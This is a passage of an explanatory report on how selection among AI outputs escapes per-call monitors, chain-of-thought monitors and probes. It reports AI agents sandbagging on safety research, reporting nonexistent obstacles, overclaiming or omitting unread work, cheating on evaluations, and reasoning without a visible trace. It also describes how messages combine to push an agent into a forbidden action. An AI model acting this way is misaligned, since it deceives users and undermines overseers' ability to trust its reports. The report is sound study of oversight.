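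The same researchers built a detector that uses a list of the ways reports tend to go wrong and compares each claim in a report with the record of the work before it. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same underlying model caught 60% when it had the same records but only a general request to find unfaithful claims, so access to the record was not enough to get the best result.

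Such a detector can't count attempts that are missing from the record. If the software ran the thirty analyses in separate calls and passed only the Friday result to the call that writes the report, that call's input contains no trace of the others. The report could describe a single analysis without contradicting anything in that input. Some agents also fail to keep required records. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tested AI agents on open research problems, found inadequate required files or records in 128 of 135 submissions, a category that includes training logs and the record of attempted work.

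Reports can also leave the attempts out. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes InnovationEval, an evaluation in which agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and disclosed this in passing or not at all. Their transcripts showed that they were aware of the practice, so a monitor could have found evidence of it in their reasoning. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 68% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. A monitor can check a claim of completeness against the agent's context, but flagging an omission also requires knowing what the report should have disclosed.

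### Fact-checking the shown answer

A fact-check can catch a false answer like the shop owner's without any information about the pool. If best-of-8 shows such an answer in 57% of cases, as in the earlier flattery example, a checker that catches nine in ten would reduce that to about 6%. It would not reveal that the selector caused the false answers, but it would prevent most of the harm.

Real checkers fall well short of this on difficult material. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a study in which model reviewers found almost all the flaws that researchers had planted in statistical workflows, but also flagged 17–50% of the correct scripts. Even at 17%, a reviewer that checked eight correct candidates would wrongly flag at least one 77% of the time, if its errors were independent. The paper also cites a benchmark of real discrepancies between papers and their code,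 where the best models found 47% of them.

Even a flawless checker would pass the Friday finding and some biased choices too. For example, a model might write eight accurate summaries of a medical trial that differ in emphasis. If the selector always picks the most encouraging one, the patient gets a more optimistic picture than the model usually gives, even though every sentence is true.

A check on one call at a time therefore still can't detect selection among accurate candidates when code or a person makes the choice, the calls run separately, and no call reads or describes the pool. The published result doesn't show the size of the pool either. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examines public rankings of language models, where a company may test many private variants and publish only the best. The audit can estimate whether a company's lead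 would survive a correction for this selection, but only by assuming how many variants there were. It uses 27, the only documented figure, which comes from a different leaderboard.

### Giving a reviewing model the pool

Many developers now use a second model to review the first model's work. Whether the reviewer can detect a selection effect depends largely on what the operator gives it to read.

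OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a Codex feature, judges an agent's requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent normally works. The reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript with user messages, the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and returns a decision with an explanation. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it approves about 99% of these requests and never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox. Picking one of several patches there needs no extra permission, so the choice would not trigger a review.

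A code reviewer judges the finished work, and does it better with more context. Earlier automated reviewers usually received only the changed lines of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI gave a GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole repository and let it run code, the reviewer found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. But a repository normally contains the chosen patch and not the rejected samples, so the extra context improves the review of that patch without showing that someone chose it from several.

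Giving the reviewer the pool lets it compare candidates, which can be easier than judging one alone. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models score answers one at a time on a five-point scale. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred answer higher than the rejected one only 50% of the time, largely because many pairs tied. Showing both answers together can reduce this problem. A reviewer that reads only the shop owner's flattering answer might well overlook the sales figure, but it is much less likely to do so if it also reads seven other answers that correct the figure.

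Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help a model detect selection. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, 200 AI-generated research projects, half of which had reported the best results after seeing them all. From the paper alone, the model caught 32% of these cases and wrongly flagged 25% of the sound projects. With the logs and code as well, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%. If one project in ten had the problem, a flag based on the paper alone would be right about 12% of the time, and a flag based on the full record about 22%, which is still a weak basis for accusing anyone. Current models would probably make better use of the logs, but they would gain less when reading the paper alone, since no reader can find rejected samples that a paper doesn't mention.

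A reviewer can detect an undisclosed pool from that pool alone, by counting thirty analyses and seeing that the user received one. Establishing that the choice was biased usually takes several pools. A selector that ignores flattery would still show the only flattering candidate among eight about one time in eight, but it would do so for three such requests in a row only about one time in 512.

A reviewer can also correct a model that makes the selection. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a single model judging between answers when known biases were present was right 80.5% of the time. Adding GPT-4o as a fixed auditor raised this to 82.4%, and choosing the auditor to suit each type of bias raised it to 88.4%. Most of the gain therefore depended on knowing which bias to expect, and an operator who has never examined the selector may not know.

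### When harmless messages add up

Checking items one at a time can also miss their combined effect when nobody has selected among them. For example, a group of AI agents may exchange messages that are each acceptable but together persuade one agent to break a rule. This is combination rather than selection, because the agent that breaks the rule has read all the messages and the effect doesn't depend on discarding any of them.

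Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, tested this by deleting messages and asking the agent to decide again. The method measures support, h, which is the log-odds that the agent takes the forbidden action rather than the permitted one, kept within fixed limits. If M is the full set of messages and ∅ is the empty set, each message i has two scores:

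necessity = h(M) − h(M without i)

sufficiency = h(i alone) − h(∅)

Two agents might separately tell a third that it is safe to turn off backups, where either message would be enough to persuade it. Both messages have high sufficiency, but each has a necessity near zero because deleting one leaves the other in place. A test that deletes one message at a time would therefore show no effect from either.

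Chidichimo generated conversations with planted messages of this kind. With redundant pairs, the agent broke the rule 99% of the time. Removing the strongest single message lowered this to 81%, while removing the group that the method identified lowered it to 7%. With three interchangeable messages, removing the strongest one made no difference, and removing the group left violations at 10%. Redundancy was also the most common pattern when agents wrote their own messages, accounting for 61% of the 485 violations that Chidichimo could analyse. Removing one message does work when the agent needs two messages together, because it breaks the combination.

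Current models can find these groups when they see the whole conversation. GPT-6 Astra identified exactly the planted messages in 2,516 of 2,520 conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in all 1,779 that it answered, but it refused the other 741. Both models were told which forbidden action to explain, but an operator whose system has a selection effect may not know that anything has gone wrong.

Combination is also easier to monitor in one respect, because the deciding agent has every message in its context and a monitor on that one call can read them all. When code does the selecting, no single call contains the whole pool, so the monitor has to get it from somewhere else.

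## What reasoning monitors and internal probes can detect

Even a perfect lie detector could not distinguish the two pipelines in the previous section, because they differ only after the calls have finished. The detector's accuracy would still matter to the user, because catching some of the false or flattering candidates leaves a biased selector fewer of them to choose from.

### How a chain-of-thought monitor works

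*OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds a chain-of-thought monitor from a small language model. The monitor receives the task, the reasoning and a description of the behaviour to look for, but not the final answer. Software splits long reasoning into overlapping windows and adds the task and description to each. For each window, the monitor computes the probability that the behaviour shaped the reasoning and was not merely mentioned in it. It then averages the two highest probabilities and raises an alarm if the average passes a fixed threshold.

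In the Friday pipeline, the software would run this monitor thirty times, each time with a description such as "the model leaves out unfavourable results". A working monitor would return a low probability for every analysis.

Yan and colleagues compared nine monitors, scoring each by multiplying the share of bad runs it caught by the share of good runs it passed. A coin toss would score 25 out of 100. When the description was specific, the best score was 97 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 65 for deception and 44 for reward hacking. A monitor could score 65 by catching about 80% of deceptive runs and wrongly flagging about 20% of honest ones. At those rates, it would raise about six false alarms per request on the Friday pipeline, whichever analysis the manager saw.

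*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, introduced the scoring method and proposed three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must recognise from the reasoning that the hint affected the response. A process test checks whether the reasoning reveals a particular step, such as the use of a theorem. In an outcome-property test, the monitor must predict a feature of the output. For example, in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), the monitor had to predict whether a model would give a misleading answer or claim to have finished when it should have admitted that information was missing.

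OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a summary of Guan and colleagues' work, reports that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, and that monitors limited to actions and outputs do far worse than monitors that read the reasoning. Reading the chain of thought is therefore worthwhile when a single run may contain something misleading. But each of these tests covers one model's response to one input, and identifying which of thirty responses has the lowest p-value requires comparing all thirty.

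### Why hard misbehaviour should leave a written trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) makes the best-known case for reasoning monitors. Its argument rests on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, which passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a fixed number of layers. Results from later layers can reach earlier ones only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough series of steps that each depend on the last therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. If causing serious harm takes such a series, as planning undetected sabotage probably does, some of the plan should appear in the text.

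Models also tend to write out reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward. They consider this tendency less dependable than the need for working memory, because training could remove it. They also say that the written part of a plan might look harmless while the rest stays in the activations, and that some harms may need little reasoning.

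Selection breaks this argument's assumption that a model has to do the work that causes the harm. Misleading the hospital manager takes thirty routine analyses and a search for the smallest p-value. Each analysis would be just as routine if it were the only one. The search takes twenty-nine comparisons, which one line of code can make without a language model. A model that wrote down every step of its thinking would produce thirty complete records with no sign of deception, and longer reasoning would only add more detail about the individual analyses.

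A learned selector may not write out any reasoning either. A typical reward model outputs only a score, so it has no chain of thought that could reveal the bias toward agreement that Shapira and colleagues measured.

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists internal activations, chain of thought, actions in the outside world and communication between agents as the places where overseers can look for trouble. A sort by p-value has no activations or reasoning and sends no messages to other agents. Its only action in the outside world is to display an accurate sentence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Under that definition, a record of all thirty analyses would count as evidence if someone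 kept one.

### How much models can do without writing

The argument from working memory has also become weaker for a model's own misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports AISI's tests of the properties that make models easy to monitor. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes at most. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate analysis, gives a similar estimate of probably 15 to 40 minutes, with anything from eight minutes to an hour possible.

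Models have also become better at controlling what they write. In OpenAI's tests on reasoning of roughly a thousand tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. AISI found the same trend, but models still struggled to leave out specified content over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested models that had explicit instructions to do this, and has no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use. Across twelve models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that whether more control went with worse monitoring depended on the kind of control and on the test.

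OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better, and models with certain architectural changes, can do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers call measures of both abilities imperfect proxies, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

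Misbehaviour can also be missing from a model's chain of thought when the model isn't trying to hide it. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models often did not reason about the cheating in their chain of thought. When asked afterwards, they named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI does not think they were trying to deceive anyone.

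These results mean that a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence that a pipeline's candidate answer is sound. If the model can spot the mistake in the shop owner's sales figure without writing it down, it can also decide to praise the plan anyway and leave that decision out of its reasoning. A selector that favours praise may then show the owner an answer whose reasoning looks as if the model had simply missed the mistake.

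### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

A model may need its written reasoning to reach an answer and still omit something that affected it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. In one task, the model received up to 22 facts about a patient, such as age, sex and laboratory values, and had to choose among ten thyroid conditions.

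To measure the influence of one fact, the researchers removed the sentence containing it and ran the model many times with and without that sentence. Write p₁ for the share of correct diagnoses with the fact present and p₀ for the share with it absent. The smallest share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced is

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the model is right 50% of the time when given the patient's sex and 40% of the time without it, R is 20%. The true share may be higher, because the fact may also have influenced some answers the model would have got right anyway.

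A second language model then read the reasoning behind each correct answer and judged whether that reasoning used the fact or only repeated it. The monitorability score is the share of correct answers whose reasoning used the fact, divided by R and capped at 1. If R is 20% and the reasoning uses the fact in 1% of correct answers, the score is 0.05.

Bürger and colleagues restricted their main result to cases where the model needed to reason in writing, meaning it had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis otherwise. Even in these cases, patient sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never presented either as a factor in its written reasoning. The researchers checked the second model's labels by hand and agreed with 93% to 95% of them.

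The patient's sex and the thyroxine field affected the answer mostly by changing the model's written reasoning, which almost never named the cause. To test whether the model instead adjusted its answer after reasoning, the researchers took reasoning it had written without one of these facts, inserted the fact at the point where the model had settled on a diagnosis, and recomputed the answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field.

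An earlier study by Emmons and colleagues found nearly perfect monitoring when models needed to reason in writing. Bürger and colleagues suggest that their results differ because of how much consecutive thinking the monitored factor itself requires. A model can take a patient's sex into account a little at a time while working on other things. They expect monitoring to become reliable when a factor needs many steps in a row, but have not tested that. Their tasks were harmless, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems probably have. Also, a model could get full marks on the score by listing every fact as influential.

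The method measures influence only across many responses. Bürger and colleagues cannot tell whether the patient's sex affected any one correct diagnosis, since the model might have been right without it. The same limit applies to selection. If best-of-8 shows the shop owner a flattering answer, a single call might have produced one too, so an operator can measure what the selector added only by comparing rates over many requests. This comparison takes less new sampling, because an operator who keeps the pool already has a sample of what the model produces without selection, whereas Bürger and colleagues had to draw up to 2,000 new responses for each patient, fact and condition.

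OpenAI used a similar comparison to measure a problem in one of its own models. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the AI commentator Zvi, quotes OpenAI's account. Researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles when it worked on safety research. In most of these sessions, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it as misalignment. The researchers then gave the model matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on capabilities. It completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the tasks were presented as safety research and 16% when they were presented as capabilities work. This fault was in the model rather than in a selector, and its motive is unclear, but monitors of single sessions had missed it, and researchers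 had to compare groups of runs to measure it.

### Parallel reasoning

Some systems generate a pool of candidates within what looks like one answer. In parallel reasoning, a model writes several trajectories for one question, each a complete chain of thought ending in a candidate answer, and an aggregator turns them into a single result. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several aggregators, which differ greatly in how much they leave for a monitor to read.

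| Aggregator | What the user gets | What a monitor on the last model call can read |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common answer | One trajectory, since code counts the votes |
| Reward selection | The answer from the highest-scoring trajectory | One trajectory and perhaps its score |
| Aggregation in context | A new answer from a model that reads all the trajectories | Every trajectory and the new reasoning |
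| Test-time training | A new answer from a model briefly trained on the trajectories | The question and the new reasoning |

A majority vote strengthens whatever the model usually does, so it reduces rare errors but makes common ones more common. If a model agrees with a user's mistake in 60% of its trajectories, the winning answer in a vote among nine agrees 73% of the time. If the model agrees in only 10%, the winning answer agrees less than once in a thousand requests. A user who sees only the winning answer also cannot tell whether the vote was nine to nothing or five to four.

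A per-call monitor has its best chance of detecting deception that emerges from selection when aggregation happens in context, because the model that writes the answer has the whole pool of trajectories in its input. But each trajectory makes that input longer, and Wu and colleagues note that language models make poor use of very long inputs full of distractions. A language model used as the monitor would have the same difficulty.

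Wu and colleagues propose test-time training, which avoids the long input by adjusting a small set of extra weights to the trajectories. The adapted model then answers from the question alone. On a set of competition problems where all eight trajectories were wrong, a 4-billion-parameter model adapted this way solved about 70%, while voting necessarily scored zero. The factor-N limit does not apply, because the final answer need not be one of the candidates. A chain-of-thought monitor on the last call would receive new reasoning with no sign of the eight attempts that shaped it. The attempts would change the activations that a probe reads, but the probe would need a baseline from the unadapted model to detect the change.

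Outside observers may not receive even one complete trajectory. According to the GPT-6 Astra model card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, the interface for programmers did not consistently supply reasoning summaries during AISI's evaluation. On long simulated cybersecurity runs, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. A customer missing these summaries could not check the reasoning behind an answer, let alone compare it with other attempts. Codex gives users much more to compare because it lets them see all the attempts at a coding task.

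### What a probe computes

A probe does not need written reasoning. For each training statement, the developer records the model's activations at one layer, a list of several thousand numbers for each token. Call this list h. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

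Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until dishonest examples score high and honest ones score low. In use, software averages the scores over an answer's tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The developer might set the threshold so that 1% of honest answers trigger an alarm.

What the probe detects depends on its training examples. A truth probe learns from true and false factual statements, and a deception probe learns from cases where a model states something while treating it as false. Suppose the chatbot recognises the shop owner's mistaken sales figure but praises the plan anyway. Its activations may show both the recognition and the choice to say otherwise, so a deception probe has a reasonable chance of catching the answer. If the chatbot overlooks the mistake, its answer is just as harmful to the owner, but it has not said anything it treats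 as false.

Neither probe would detect anything in the Friday analysis, because the sentence is true and the model treats it as true. The manager would change their mind if they knew that twenty-nine other analyses exist, but the activations don't contain that fact because no text about those analyses entered the call. A developer could try a probe for weak evidence, and the model may well represent a p-value of 0.04 as weak. But the probe would give a single planned test with that p-value the same score as the best of thirty.

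### How well lie detection works

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on Anthropic's Claude models that lie in known circumstances. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the user asked neutrally, but wrongly when the user seemed to want the answer for something harmful. In another, the researchers had trained a model to follow secret instructions and deny knowing about them.

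They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Asking the model whether its own statement was truthful scored 0.82 on average. The best method, which put the same question to a version of the model with extra training in honesty, scored 0.88. Truth probes did worse than these simple methods.

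An AUROC of 0.88 is less useful when false alarms must be rare. If the scores for lies and honest answers both follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC catches about 25% of lies when it flags 1% of honest answers, and about 65% when it flags 10%. The study used no labelled examples from the situations it tested, because developers most need lie detection where they cannot check the answers themselves. A probe trained on labelled examples from one product might do better on that product. All the models in the study are now old, and most of the tests had written reasoning switched off.

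One of the test models had a bias that selection could also produce. An earlier team had trained it to exploit known biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. Wang and colleagues asked the model about its goals, and its denials gave the detectors false statements to find. Suppose instead that an honest chatbot writes eight recipes and a reward model with the same bias picks the one with chocolate. The user gets the same skewed recipe, but the chatbot has no hidden goal and can truthfully deny favouring chocolate.

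OpenAI uses probes as one of several layers of monitoring. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript. The system monitors all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs. In September, it flagged a model's unauthorised access to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Even a moderately accurate probe can be useful in this system because later layers can dismiss its false alarms. An investigating agent could also notice a model picking among its own attempts if the transcript includes them, but a sort that runs in separate software would not appear there.

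### Running a probe over the whole pool

Comparing a probe's alarm rate on the shown answers with its rate on the whole pool, as described earlier, might still help detect biased choice. Wang and colleagues' task was to sort responses into honest and dishonest ones, so it does not measure what happens when a selector chooses among them. An experiment could measure this with two sets of requests.

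For the first set, the researcher would give the data assistant tables of random numbers, so that any apparent link arises by chance. The assistant would run thirty accurate analyses of each table, and the researcher would record the probe's score for each analysis. One version of the software would show an analysis picked at random, and a second would show the one with the lowest p-value. If the tests are independent, the first version would show a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of requests, and the second in 79%. The average probe score should be about the same in both. If it differed, the most likely reason would be wording, since a model may describe a small p-value more confidently and a probe may react to that confidence. The researcher could check this by having the assistant use the same sentence template for every result.

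For the second set, the assistant would review business plans that contain a known mistake. Suppose 10% of its candidate answers knowingly praise a flawed plan, and the probe catches 65% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag about 16% of all candidates. If best-of-8 selection always picks a flattering answer when one is available, 57% of the shown answers would be flattering, and the probe would flag about 41% of all shown answers. Over 300 requests, that is roughly 124 flagged answers, compared with about 47 under random selection. The probe would therefore reveal a strong bias in the selector, even though it is too unreliable to judge any single answer.

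The increase alone would not prove that the extra answers are dishonest, because it would also appear if the scorer gave higher scores to warm writing and the probe reacted to warmth. The researcher would need to check a sample of flagged and unflagged answers against the known mistakes. The second half of the experiment also depends on the model detecting the mistake. When the model misses it, the probe may score its false praise no higher than an honest correction, and the selector could pick that praise more often without changing the probe's average.

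### When a model makes the choice

Defenders of these monitors can reply that models increasingly make the selection themselves, as Cursor's judge does. An agent that decides to report only Friday's result might write in its reasoning that the user wants a finding and that the null results would only confuse them. A chain-of-thought monitor could flag that sentence, and a deception probe might flag the report as the agent writes it. Despite their own results, Bürger and colleagues cite earlier work by Baker and colleagues in which monitors reliably caught frontier models reward hacking on coding tasks.

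The reply also applies to some selectors made of code. If a coding agent wrote the rule that sorts by p-value, its reasoning at the time may explain why. Monitors can also compare an agent's report with the record of its work, which may matter more with newer models. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work.

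But choosing is usually much easier than the work Korbak and colleagues had in mind. A model that can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without writing anything can pick the more flattering of two answers the same way. The model therefore does not have to write out its reasons for a choice, and a monitor depends on it doing so anyway. The judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested were swayed by invented dates but often did not mention them when giving their reasons. A judge that is unaware of its bias is not lying about it, so a probe may not detect the bias either.

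An operator can make detection more likely by telling the monitor exactly what to look for. In Yan and colleagues' tests for sycophancy, the specific description included a cue, such as an authority who favours answer B, while the general one mentioned only giving way to outside pressure. Grok-4.6, a general-purpose model used as the monitor, scored 76 with specific descriptions and 35 with general ones. OwlSight, which had specialised training, scored about 78 with both. For a call that chooses among analyses, a specific description might be "the model prefers a result because it is striking and does not report how many it examined".

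## Selection effects measured in working AI systems

Researchers have measured selection effects in AI systems that write research papers, analyse data, assess product changes and compete in chatbot rankings.

### Automated research

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a program on the first, compare versions of it on the second (the validation set), and use the third (the test set) once, at the end, to estimate how well the program will do on new data. Picking the version with the highest test score tends to make that estimate too high, because the highest score is usually partly luck.

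Luo and colleagues tested whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 pick results this way. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so no model could have learned the answers in training. From each of 20 research projects, they took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They made a copy of each set with the test scores reversed, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A selection step that ignored the test set would choose the same way from both versions. Each system made 200 choices per version.

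| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

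Both systems relied on the test scores, which leaves the pool of tested versions undisclosed. Each score is accurate for its own run, but a reader who assumes the system tested only one version will expect too much of that version.

The reversed scores are artificial, and a careful researcher might also reject a program that does very well in validation and very badly on the test set, because it looks broken. But that doesn't justify choosing the program with the worst training and validation scores, as The AI Scientist v2 did about half the time. The AI Scientist v2 was more biased than Agent Laboratory, even though it makes its choice in a single call, which is easier to monitor.

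The experiment measured what the selection steps favor, but their effect on published scores could still be small. Suppose five programs each have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors. On a test set of 10,000 examples, the size used here, the highest scorer would on average score about half a percentage point above its true accuracy, compared with about 1.7 points on a test set of 1,000.

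The systems also differed in how they chose datasets. Luo and colleagues offered each system twenty, ranging from easy to very hard, and asked it to pick four. When the list included the best score anyone had reached on each dataset, 47% of The AI Scientist v2's picks came from the easiest group, compared with 18% without those scores. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of its selections, whatever their difficulty. That habit is careless, but unlike The AI Scientist v2's preference for easy datasets, it doesn't favour good-looking results.

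Finished papers rarely reveal these choices. A model auditing such projects caught about twice as many cases of selection on test results when it had the logs and code as well as the paper. Luo and colleagues ran the same comparison for unsuitable datasets, test data leaking into training, and misused metrics. Across all four faults, the auditor's catch rate rose from 47% with the paper alone to 78% with the logs and code added.

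With the logs and code, the auditor also falsely accused fewer sound projects of leaking data, 22% instead of 56%, but false accusations of selection stayed at about a quarter. One likely reason is that sound projects also run several experiments, so the auditor still has to work out whether the reported one was chosen for its test score. The leaks may also have been easier to find than natural ones because the researchers planted them by editing code and logs.

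### Many analysts, one dataset

Data analysis leaves more room for choice, because a question can usually be analyzed in more than one way. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents three datasets, each with one hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate. One dataset came from a study in which 29 human teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of this, and nine did not.

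The agents ran on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and made the remaining decisions themselves, such as which other variables to adjust for. Another model then audited each run's full transcript for invented results and invalid methods, and 3,303 of the 4,946 runs passed.

Even among the runs that passed, agents with the same data and hypothesis reached opposite conclusions. This spread is not itself a selection effect, because nobody selected among the runs, but it would let a selector pick between opposing conclusions. If 30% of sound analyses support a claim, someone who commissions ten has a 97% chance of getting at least one that supports it.

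Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible, told others that it was plausible, and gave a third group a neutral description. They told two more groups to look for supporting results, one within conventional practice and the other through an aggressive search for significance, known as p-hacking. From the least to the most favourable instructions, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points on a question about television news and political views, and by 66 points on a trial of AI coding tools. The instructions to search caused most of the rise, while calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

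In the groups told to search, the selection happened inside each run, where the auditor could read it. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive instructions, compared with 23% of the neutral ones. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it. A monitor that reads a whole run can therefore catch much of the selection inside it, at least when the agent is told to p-hack and searches openly.

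### A persona effect that newer models do not show

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether agents are influenced by a persona with an opinion, which is subtler than an open request to p-hack. For one of the four questions studied, whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, some agents were given a short prompt describing a researcher who believes it does, and others a prompt describing one who believes the opposite. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none were told to reach a particular result.

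Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. The twenty agents with the anti-immigration persona tended to report that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the twenty with the pro-immigration persona tended to report that it increases support. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with those views who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained in data shuffled to remove any real link between immigration and attitudes to welfare.

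In the logs, the two groups' first-round results are nearly the same. The results diverged as each agent used its earlier findings to decide what to try next, and the gap widened when the agents chose their final reports. In one case, two agents found almost the same negative link and responded in different but defensible ways. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence for its view, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and adjusted for them. Each agent chose what to report from a hundred undisclosed analyses, but that choice caused only part of the bias, because the persona also affected which analyses the agent ran.

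Most of the finished reports passed review. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of them. The researchers also gave summaries of 40 analyses to people with doctoral-level training in statistics. Three people reviewed each analysis, and a majority passed it in 31 of the 40 cases. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a user could afford many more attempts than a human analyst would make.

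In November 2026, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts on three models (*Inference After Coding Agents*, 2026). They rebuilt the published data file because it listed the wrong country for some respondents, and got similar results with both versions. The last column below compares the groups' average z-statistics (each estimate divided by its standard error). A negative number means the anti-immigration agents reported more negative effects, as their persona would suggest.

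| Model | Anti-immigration agents with a significant negative result | Pro-immigration agents with a significant positive result | Difference in average z-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 | −4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | None | None | +0.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | None | None | +0.2 |

The original result held for the model that had produced it but disappeared with the two newer ones, so it no longer describes current agents. Miao and colleagues had seen similar gaps with GPT-5.4, so the effect was not limited to one company's models.

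The newer models still select results by statistical strength, however. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna a request from a fictional researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, who wanted a policy brief to "lead with the most compelling finding". The agent ran the same regression on six measures of support for welfare. All six estimates were negative, which was unwelcome to a pro-immigration client, and the agent reported the one about support for the unemployed because it was the clearest. It led with that analysis in 13 of 20 runs of this request and in 11 of 20 runs for an anti-immigration client. The client's politics made little difference to the choice, but the request for a compelling finding may have had a large effect.

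When asked for a "compelling, defensible finding", the same model reported a significant effect in 97 of 99 simulated trials of a job programme that had no effect. The data contained nine outcomes, each measured twice. Testing each of the eighteen measurements once would produce at least one false positive about 60% of the time if they were independent, so the model must have had more options, such as different subgroups or adjustments.

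### The estimates and the verdict

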